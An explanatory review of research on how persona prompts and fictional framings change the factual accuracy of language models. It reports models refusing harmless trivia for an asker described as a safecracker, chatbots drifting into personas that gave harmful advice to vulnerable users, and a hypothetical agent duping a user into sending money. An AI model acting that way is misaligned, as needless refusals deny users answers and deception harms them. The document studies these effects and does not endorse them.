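# How fictional and persona framings change the factual accuracy of language model outputs

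## What counts as a factual error when a model plays a part?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text one word or piece of a word at a time. Most people ask a chatbot questions plainly, but anyone can also ask it to answer in the voice of a physics expert, a child, a medieval physician or a character in a novel. A persona prompt tells the model who to be, for example "You are a physics expert". A fictional framing places the question or the answer inside a story, game or imagined world. Developers can also train a model to keep one personality in every conversation. Researchers have tried to measure whether such framings make a model's answers about the real world less accurate, and whether a model that answers wrongly in role still has the knowledge to answer correctly.

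Measuring a loss of accuracy requires counting errors, and role-play makes them harder to count. Suppose someone tells a model to be a Ptolemaic astronomer, a follower of the second-century scholar Claudius Ptolemy, who put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. A user then asks about the Earth's motion, and the model answers that the Sun circles the Earth. The answer is false, but it is what the instruction called for, so two researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to score it as a mistake or a success.

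### How one model comes to have many voices

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of human writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes the result as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is how likely each possible next word is given the words so far. After the opening of a modern textbook, the most likely way to finish a sentence about the Earth and the Sun is the correct one, but after a page of ancient astronomy it is Ptolemy's, in which the Sun circles the Earth. Pretraining rewards a good prediction in both cases and has no separate reward for being right. A model that has learned to predict well can continue text in almost anyone's voice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026)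 gives the example of a model that can simulate both a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax.

Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. Developers then train it further on conversations and reinforce the replies that human raters or another model prefer. The result is the default assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays when nobody has set another role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the model as "only designed to play one participant, called the assistant".

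An operator can bring out one of the model's other voices with a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation and that users typically do not see. For their astronomer, von Klinski and colleagues use the system prompt "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer", and one of their questions is whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. (The astronomer is one of 15 anti-factual personas, roles whose beliefs contradict established facts, in their test set for lie detectors.) When the system prompt is instead "You are a helpful assistant", the same models answer correctly. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user can also lead a chatbot into a quite different part without meaning to, because the opening description of a character is short and the conversation extends or overwrites it.

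### Scoring the astronomer

Accuracy measures whether a statement matches the world, and fidelity measures whether it matches what the character would believe. The astronomer's sentence about the Sun fails on accuracy and passes on fidelity, but the two scores sometimes agree.

| The astronomer's answer | Against the world | Against the role | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun circles the Earth | False | Fits | In-character falsehood |
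| The Moon is farther away than the Sun | False | Does not fit | Ordinary error |
| The Earth circles the Sun | True | Does not fit | Accurate, out of role |
| The Moon circles the Earth | True | Fits | Accurate, in role |
| A refusal to answer | No score | Depends on the question | Abstention |

An in-character falsehood is a false statement that the assigned role would be expected to make. An ordinary error is a false statement that the role does not call for. For example, Ptolemy placed the Moon nearer than the Sun, so a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer makes an ordinary error if it says the Sun is nearer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the same contrast in experiments on historical figures. For each figure, the paper uses false claims that the person would have endorsed (for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" transmits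 light waves) and false claims on matched topics that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false, so a difference in how the model handles them points to the role and not to falsehood in general.

Abstention is more complicated than the table shows. A model may decline to answer because it was trained to refuse the subject, or because its role requires it. A model playing Darwin in 1882, for example, should deny knowing about DNA.

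An answer is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, but when a model plays a part, it is not obvious who the speaker is. If a model playing a sincere Ptolemaic astronomer says that the Sun orbits the Earth, the answer is honest coming from the astronomer, but coming from the default assistant it would be a mistake or a lie. By convention, von Klinski and colleagues judge every answer against the default belief, meaning what the default assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. They put each question to the model five times under the helpful-assistant prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words, and threw out the questions on which its answer disagreed with established fact. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, whatever role the model is playing, so the astronomer's answer is a lie too. This may seem an odd use of the word,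 but because the default assistant gets every remaining question right, a wrong answer in role cannot be put down to plain ignorance.

Another way to study a model's beliefs is to examine its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to separate true statements from false ones using these activations. Sturgeon and colleagues fit theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements, then use it to score new claims. If the probe rated the claim about the Sun's orbit as false even under the astronomer prompt, that would suggest that the role had changed the output but not the stored knowledge. This interpretation is uncertain because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, a probe may track something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They use "belief" only as shorthand.

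The framing effect is accuracy with the framing minus accuracy on the same questions without it. Suppose a default assistant gets 90 of 100 astronomy questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. As the Ptolemaic astronomer, the same model gets 60 right, so the framing effect is −30 percentage points. Its 40 failures are 25 in-character falsehoods, 10 ordinary errors and 5 abstentions. Of the 30 lost points, 25 therefore come from the model doing what the prompt asked, 3 from extra abstentions and only 2 from extra ordinary errors. Another model could have the same framing effect entirely because of extra ordinary errors.

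The result also depends on how abstentions are treated. If only answered questions count, the scores become 90 out of 98 and 60 out of 95, and the effect shrinks to about −29 points. The change is small here, but it could be very large if a role led the model to decline half the questions.

### Is there anyone behind the role?

Whether falsehoods told in character count as factual errors depends partly on what one takes a chatbot to be. Shanahan and colleagues argue that it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that the helpful assistant is itself a character and the base model has no authentic voice underneath its characters. They compare the model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. Many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

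They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had not settled on one at the start. By the same reasoning, there was no settled speaker either, so the question of whether the model really believes that the Sun circles the Earth has no literal answer. The belief belongs to the astronomer it is playing, since the model itself has no beliefs.

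Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood. It can make something up, it can say something false "in good faith" because it is playing a truthful character but has wrong information in its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), or it can play a deceiver. They suggest that one can tell these apart from the chatbot's behaviour. When the model answers the same question many times, made-up answers vary widely, while good-faith errors stay much the same. A deceiver's answers may also stay much the same, but they are likely to differ across conversations, because a good liar has to fit the lie to what each listener already knows.

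The astronomer does not fit neatly into this scheme. The character is sincere, so the answer is not deception, and it would presumably stay the same on every repeat, so it is not invention. The closest category is good faith. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate it with a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France as the reigning champions. That model could not name the right champions in any role, whereas the model playing the astronomer gives the right answer about the Earth once the prompt is removed. A reader can't tell from a single wrong sentence whether the model lacks the fact or the role kept it out of the answer.

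The role-play view applies less clearly to the chatbots people use, nearly all of which have been trained beyond the base model stage. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they say it is unclear how later training affects their metaphor; the line between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. So the default assistant may have a better claim than the astronomer to be "the speaker", if only because developers have worked so hard to make it the character that appears when no other is requested.

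von Klinski and colleagues accept a good part of the role-play view and still count the astronomer's sentence as a lie. Their reason is practical. Users meet the same incorrect content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it, and many of the risks downstream are the same. A reader who comes away thinking that the Sun circles the Earth is misinformed, and an account of simulated characters does nothing to change that. Shanahan and colleagues concede something similar about actions. If an AI agent dupes a user into sending real money to a real bank account, they write, it would be "little consolation" to learn that the agent was only playing a role.

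The force of this objection depends on whether the reader knows about the framing, which neither accuracy nor fidelity measures. Whoever typed the astronomer prompt knows what they asked for, so the answer doesn't deceive them. A student who finds the answer pasted on a website without the prompt lacks that knowledge, as does the user of an app whose operator set the role where users can't see it. Conversations can also slide into a role gradually. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work in which chatbots talking with emotionally vulnerable users drifted into other personas and gave harmful advice.

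### What developers' rules allow

The companies that make chatbots have to decide whether the astronomer breaks a rule against lying. OpenAI's approach relies on ranking instructions. In the 2025 version of its Spec, nobody outside the company can override the root and system rules. Developers or users can explicitly set aside the defaults below these, and context alone can override the guidelines at the bottom. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

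The rule on truth is firmer than that. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the 2025 wording: "Do not lie, either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, lists it as a user-level rule, which means the user has to set it aside explicitly. Asking the model outright to play a Ptolemaic astronomer seems to do so, since the part requires untrue statements. The case is less clear when such an astronomer happens to appear in a long story.

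OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, with its guidance reorganised around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). On a natural reading, this concerns the model's own knowledge and conduct, which leaves room for a model playing an astronomer to stay in role on request, but much less room once the user stops playing and sincerely asks whether the Earth moves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking of principles fundamentally unchanged, with user-level principles still open to explicit override.

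A chosen personality gets less latitude than a requested role. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to never letting customization in its own products, such as ChatGPT, override anything above the guideline level. Mowshowitz reports that this group of principles is unchanged. A user who picks a breezy or cynical manner in the settings has not asked for falsehoods by doing so.

A role hidden from the user is a harder case. Developers can also override user-level defaults, and OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of developers' messages. On its own, the ranking would let a developer assign the astronomer role without the user knowing, though other rules in the document may restrict this. The current Spec also has a separate rule for actions, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise,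 even if the task looks like a simulation. So a model playing a swindler may narrate a bank transfer, but it should not assume that a transfer it actually makes is part of the story.

In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Under an approach like Anthropic's, the natural question is whether an honest agent could speak the astronomer's line. Most people would say that an honest actor can, as long as the audience knows it is watching a play.

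## Does an expert persona make answers more accurate?

Most people who write persona prompts at work want fewer mistakes, as when someone types "You are an expert tax lawyer" before a tax question. The Ptolemaic astronomer prompt, by contrast, calls for false answers. Expert personas are easier to score because the role doesn't call for falsehoods, so any false answer is an ordinary error.

### How the advice spread

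The companies that make the models did much to popularise expert personas. OpenAI's prompting guide advised users to give the chatbot a role ("You are an expert …"), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*, and Google Cloud lists "Assign a role" among its best practices. In earlier documentation, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful way to use a system prompt and listed "enhanced accuracy" first among its benefits, illustrated with pairs of sample answers. In one pair, Claude finds a software contract broadly standard when given no role, but urges the reader not to sign when the prompt makes it the general counsel of a large technology company. The second prompt also mentions that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect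 of the role.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had a model imagine the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. For a question about the effects of deforestation, the description might begin "You are an environmental scientist". They applied the method to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with 52,000 varied instructions. The expert answers were reportedly judged better 48.5% of the time, but on overall quality, which included helpfulness and relevance as well as accuracy. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured only accuracy, on a set of reasoning tests, and found an average gain of 1%, which could easily be due to chance (p = .21).

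Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, found that role prompts produced more accurate answers than plain questions on most of twelve benchmarks. Role prompts also beat questions followed by an instruction to think step by step. They interpreted the role as an implicit trigger for chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If they are right, the gains come from the written reasoning rather than from any expertise in the role. Role prompts should then do little for questions that only require remembering a fact, or for newer models that reason before answering without being told to.

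Anthropic has since changed its advice. *Prompting best practices*, its guide for current models, recommends giving Claude a role because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone." The guide's section on roles makes no claim about accuracy.

### Two large tests find little benefit

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations and many relationships such as mother or friend. The study put 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, to open models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). No role improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin over asking the question without one. Most made no detectable difference, and a few lowered accuracy, as the ecologist role did for Mistral. Larger models were not consistently less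 prone to this drop. More roles lowered accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while none had a detectable effect on the 7-billion and 72-billion Qwen models.

Matching the role to the subject helped only slightly. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a role from the question's own field, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by 0.004 compared with a role from another field, or about four more correct answers in a thousand.

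Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise a lot if someone could pick the best of the 162 roles separately for each question. A good part of this gain may be luck, because a model that wavers between two answers will probably give the right one at least once in 162 slightly different prompts, whatever those prompts say. They tried to predict the best role in advance, including with classifiers trained for the purpose. Most of these methods did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

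*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, tested six widely used commercial models that the previous study left out, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 198 biology, physics and chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65%. They also answered 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question to make guessing less useful. The researchers asked every question 25 times in each condition because a model's answers to hard questions vary between tries. Lennart Meincke, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that a model may get such a question right only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts.

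The personas were eight "world-class" experts in different fields, plus a layperson, a young child and a toddler. The baseline also included a slight role, since GPQA's default system prompt describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant". On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat this baseline for any model, and a physics expert did no better on physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert, and the report lists nine significant losses.

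Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. It did somewhat better on MMLU-Pro with all five expert personas tested there. The engineering expert raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). All five comparisons use the same baseline, so they are not independent confirmations. The gain also covers law and chemistry questions, for which an engineer has no special qualification. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the series, showed no significant gain on the same questions, and Basil and colleagues treat the 2.0 Flash result as a quirk of that model.

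Low-knowledge roles hurt accuracy more. The toddler prompt, which described a four-year-old who believes the moon is made of cheese, lowered accuracy in four of the six models, and all three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. At least some of these wrong answers are in-character falsehoods, as with other simulated children, because a realistic toddler couldn't answer graduate chemistry questions. However, for reasons nobody has explained well, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up".

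When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in a field unrelated to the question, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. These abstentions fit the role, since an economist might well decline a question about particle physics, but they don't help someone who wants an answer.

### Can a persona interfere with recall?

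Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on the full MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal persona such as "You are a STEM expert", and 66.3% with a description about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. These are framing effects of −3.6 and −5.3 percentage points. The paper does not name the model beside these figures, but it was probably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a baseline of 71.7% elsewhere in the paper. All the models in the study are open, and nearly all are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

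This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was one of those that Zheng and colleagues found insensitive to every role. A loss of 3.6 points on their 2,410 questions would have meant about 87 fewer correct answers, which they would probably have noticed. Hu and colleagues' scoring method may be part of the reason for the difference. They gave the model five solved examples and the question, then counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rated most probable as its answer, instead of letting it write one. This keeps refusals and rambling replies from affecting the score, but a prompt can also shift the letters' probabilities for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

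The results for individual models suggest that something like this happened. The "matched persona" column shows accuracy when the researchers chose a persona for each group of subjects.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not reported | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
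| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% |

Llama's 22-point drop includes a fall in social science from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. For social science and a mixed group of other subjects, Hu and colleagues used a description of a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" in place of an expert persona. The prompt probably disturbed how the model chose between letters, since calling a model helpful is unlikely to erase most of its knowledge of social science.

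In this comparison, Qwen scored 68.3% on STEM questions with the STEM expert persona and 63.6% on humanities questions with the humanities expert persona, the same as without a persona. The entire loss came from the other two groups, which used the helpful-assistant description. Elsewhere the paper reports that expert personas reduced accuracy in all four groups, so the size of the loss, and perhaps whether there is one, depends on details of the set-up.

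Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates the model's instruction-following mode and weakens its factual recall. They did not test this directly, but some of their results fit. Longer personas did more harm than shorter ones. Llama, which they rank as most optimised for system prompts, lost far more accuracy than Mistral, which has no default system prompt.

The empty system prompt is a problem for this account. If instructions compete with recall, removing them should improve accuracy or leave it unchanged, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four models the researchers tested this way. Another explanation also fits these results: a model is most accurate with the kind of prompt it met most often in training, and any departure from that lowers accuracy. A long persona is a bigger departure than a short one, and an unfamiliar system prompt would lower accuracy more in a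 model that follows its system prompt closely. Separating the two explanations would require comparing personas with equally long passages that assign no role.

Results for written answers are also mixed. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that another model marks from 1 to 10. Expert personas lowered the marks for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10), and raised them for extracting information (0.65), STEM (0.60) and reasoning (0.40). They argue that personas hurt tasks that depend on recall and strict logic, and help tasks that depend on format and tone. This explanation seems partly post hoc, because they also list reasoning among the abilities that personas damage, even though the reasoning marks rose. With ten questions per category, many of these differences are also within the noise.

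When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, it correctly answered 35/36, but when it answered as a mathematician, it miscounted the possible outcomes. Across the MT-Bench mathematics questions, the persona lowered Mistral's average score from 9.05 to 6.10. Yet when Mistral rated its own answers one at a time, it gave the mathematician's answer the higher score in 68 of 100 comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards long, elaborate answers. The same bias could have raised the ratings of expert answers in the early studies that compared overall quality.

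Two of the models, R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, are reasoning-distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the worked reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, these models improved at reasoning, coding and STEM with almost any persona, relevant or not. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on the persona's expertise, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text strengthened the models' chains of reasoning. Both models still did worse on MMLU with a persona.

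Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system that uses personas only where they help. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without an expert persona, and compares the two answers twice, reversing their order the second time. The persona's answer must win both times. The researchers train a small add-on to the network to reproduce the winning answers, and a gate turns the add-on on or off for each new question. For Qwen, the gate activated it for about 6% of MMLU questions, so the system answered most of these factual questions without a persona, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The gate activated it for roughly three quarters of harmful requests, where a persona makes the model more likely to refuse. The average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

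### Evidence in favour of expert roles

The largest reported gains come from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. The combination beat both a plain question and the step-by-step instruction alone in about two thirds of cases. The largest improvement was on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, where the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.2% to 67.3%.

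This 44-point gain probably reflects how the answers were scored, not better mathematical ability. The scoring program took the first acceptable letter or number in the output as the answer and marked the item wrong if it found none, so a role prompt that led the model to state its answer more clearly would raise the score a great deal. Without a role, the model scored 23.2% on these five-option problems, barely better than guessing, but solved about 86% of the school word problems in another test.

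The results for unsuitable roles in the same study support this reading. As a poet, GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.7% to 20.1% on the algebra problems but only from 80.6% to 77.8% on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on the algebra as a poet. Blind guessing would have scored about 20%, so the program must have been unable to read an answer in many of the model's replies, or have misread it.

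There are other reasons to discount the headline figures. For each model and test, Khan and colleagues report only the score from the best role in its best position in the prompt, and picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. They also ran no significance tests. Some models' scores fell sharply, with Gemma 3 12B dropping from 85.4% to 51.4% on OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense science.

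A smaller experiment in the paper gives better evidence that expert roles help. Khan and colleagues added an expert role without the step-by-step instruction on TriviaQA, the closest of the seven tests to plain factual questions. All six models they tried improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. They had again chosen roles that had already done well, so the true effect may be smaller, but the consistent gains suggest that an expert role can sometimes help a model with facts.

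Many people who assign a role want an explanation or some advice, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a generic expert role, and with more specific roles that two automatic methods picked from a list of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer out of 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced it.

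The average accuracy score was 4.05 both with no role and with a generic expert role, and fell to 4.01 and 3.99 with the specific roles. Scores for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to as much as 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to as little as 4.51. The expert answers therefore sounded more knowledgeable and were harder to follow, but were no more accurate. Another model assigned the accuracy scores, so they are weaker evidence than marking against an answer key.

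Medicine was one of the areas where roles did best. The average over all six qualities rose from 4.39 to 4.46 when the system chose a specific role for each medical question, and psychology showed a similar but less certain improvement. Xiao and colleagues think this is because people asking about their health often want advice, and benefit from caution and structure. For example, a cardiologist persona may well give a more careful reply to their question from someone who has had chest pain for three days and wants to know whether to worry. But the average includes marks for safety and depth, so the improvement does not show that the persona made the medical facts more accurate.

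### When the persona belongs to the person asking

A persona can also describe the user. Zheng and colleagues tested prompts of this kind ("You are talking to a lawyer") and found that they did slightly better than prompts giving the model the same role. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues studied these descriptions in more detail in *Who's Asking?* (2025), using six models and five sets of factual questions. They put a short first-person description of the asker before each question. Some descriptions suited the question, while others were random, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking where a German biologist went to university. The description never changed the correct answer to a question.

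One of the largest losses was on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. When the asker was unrelated to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell 22 percentage points, from 40.2% to 18.1%, while the other five models lost between 3 and 9 points. When the asker suited the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 47.6%, and four of the other five models also improved.

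Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the model declining to answer. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which an unrelated persona changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know something, often after answering the same question correctly without the persona. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. A model asked by a "skilled safecracker" which country's parliament is called the Vouli replied that it could not help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model took the user's persona as its own role. For example, when an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, it replied that its knowledge was focused on dentistry. The categories overlap, but few of these replies contain a false statement about the subject of the question.

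In all of these tests, the system prompt included an instruction to be an objective question-answering assistant. The effect was often larger without that instruction. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, Claude 3 Sonnet with an unrelated persona lost 89% of its baseline accuracy without the instruction and 58% with it.

Descriptions of unrelated askers affected newer models less, but some other descriptions still lowered their accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.5% on SimpleQA with no persona and 31.4% with an unrelated one. It scored 16.0% when the description said the asker was sceptical and wanted proof, and 14.5% when it said the asker believed whatever they read.

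## Does a model know less when it plays a child or a historical figure?

A model playing an expert should give its best answers, but one playing a child or a historical figure should withhold what the character could not know. It can fail by using that knowledge anyway, which is a knowledge leak. Leaked facts are usually true, so an ordinary accuracy score counts a leak as a success. The role can also cause errors about things the character should know, for example if a model playing Winston Churchill misnames the American president of 1944.

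### Simulated schoolchildren

Test designers would like to try out exam questions on simulated pupils before giving them to children, which only works if the simulated pupils make mistakes at a realistic rate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested whether models do this, using a Norwegian reading test that 2,359 pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. They told six models to answer its questions as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student might not always answer correctly. The real pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% (Mixtral 8x22B) and 98.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash).

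The real pupils' scores also varied widely, while nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to perfect. On the study's measure of similarity between sets of scores, random guessing was closer to the children than any model was. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference. Balog and Bakken did not run the models without a persona, so the size of the framing effect is unknown, but it must have been small, because a model that scored 98.5% as a child can have lost at most 1.5 points by playing one.

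Studies that include a comparison without a persona found similar results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-4o scored 95.2% on questions from the US medical licensing exam with no persona and 96.0% as a weak student. Across four tests and five OpenAI models, the weak-student persona never lowered the score by more than 3 points. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) gave 42 models the personas of low-, middle- and high-ability readers. Scores rose with the persona's ability in only 8 models, and the high-ability persona scored an average of 0.56 points higher than the low-ability one. In the median model, answers differed between personas on 23% of questions, but these differences had almost no effect on the total score.

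Some prompts lower scores, as the toddler persona did in the Wharton tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a one-sentence prompt got GPT-4 to imitate weak, average and strong test-takers, though unevenly.

Balog and Bakken told two models to act as a below-average reader who gets roughly 65–70% of questions right. Llama 3.3 70B's score hardly changed, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's came within about 7 points of the real pupils' average. Gemini had scored 97.2% as an ordinary fifth-grader, so it could still read the texts and got questions wrong because the prompt asked it to.

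A low score from a simulated child is weak evidence that the model has lost knowledge, because the role calls for mistakes and the model can make them while still having the right answers available. To show a loss, a researcher would need to find errors that the role does not call for, such as a simulated ten-year-old failing questions that nearly every ten-year-old gets right, or errors that persist when the researcher asks the same questions outside the role.

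The mistakes Gemini made on request were not very childlike either. When Balog and Bakken ranked the questions by difficulty, the rankings from two separate groups of real pupils had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, but Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the pupils'.

Taking information away worked better. The model reads the text, writes down at most four facts from it, and then answers from these notes without access to the text, so it doesn't need to pretend to have forgotten the rest. The gap between the models' average and the children's shrank from 27–30 points to 3–13 points. In a test with two of the models, keeping four random facts from a longer list worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones.

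### Recognising a boundary and keeping to it

When a model gives a character knowledge the character shouldn't have, it may have failed to detect the mismatch, or it may have detected it and used the knowledge anyway. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) built a test called *CHARM* to distinguish these failures. It covers 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia.

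In one example, the model plays William Shakespeare. The researchers first ask whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and the right answer is no. In a separate session, they ask the model, again as Shakespeare, who taught Harmon to play chess. Of the five options, only "I cannot answer that question" counts as correct. A default assistant should choose the true answer, Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage. That answer is a role-play failure when the model plays Shakespeare, because he died in 1616 and couldn't have known it.

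| Model | Recognised the boundary | Declined to answer | Recognised the boundary but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

In every model, answering despite recognising the boundary was more common than answering without recognising it. Han and colleagues then took the cases in which a model playing Shakespeare had recognised the boundary but still picked the true answer. To check whether the answer came from real knowledge, they had the model play Beth Harmon herself and asked who taught her. GPT-5.5 gave the true answer again in 98% of these cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all of them, but Qwen3 8B did so in only half.

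The last column of the table, however, overstates how much GPT-4o leaked. On questions about other people and characters, it recognised the boundary but answered anyway about 570 times, and only 60 of those answers were true. The rest were false distractors the researchers had included. The researchers prompted the model to choose the answer that the character "would most likely provide", so some of these may be GPT-4o's attempts to guess as the character would. For the newer commercial models, most of these answers were real leaks. About four in five were true for GPT-5.5, and about 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

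The kind of boundary also matters. GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary but answered anyway on 87.8% of questions about people and characters such as Harmon, and on only 4.5% of questions about modern inventions, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies. The model may break role on the Harmon question because it looks like ordinary trivia, whereas the smartphone question has no correct answer to recall.

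GPT-4o did much better when both questions came in one conversation. Once it had said, as Shakespeare, that it did not know Harmon, it declined 80.6% of the follow-up questions, compared with 10.4% when the questions came in separate sessions. Han and colleagues caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous reply. Either way, users can easily get a more believable Shakespeare by first asking whether he knows the subject.

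### Secrets in the prompt

The facts in CHARM come from the model's training, but in a game, the prompt often contains information that the character should not have. The game software records everything that happens in a scene and who can see, hear or understand each event, then passes the whole record to the model that speaks for the character.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this arrangement with 480 scenes. In one, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't speak the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model should answer as someone who didn't understand them, even though it understands Spanish.

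A character might mention a warehouse by luck, so Zhang gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Net use is the share of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact minus the share that mention the twin's. Guesses made without using the hidden fact cancel out across the pair. For example, if 75% of replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 5% mention the twin's object or place, net use is 70 percentage points.

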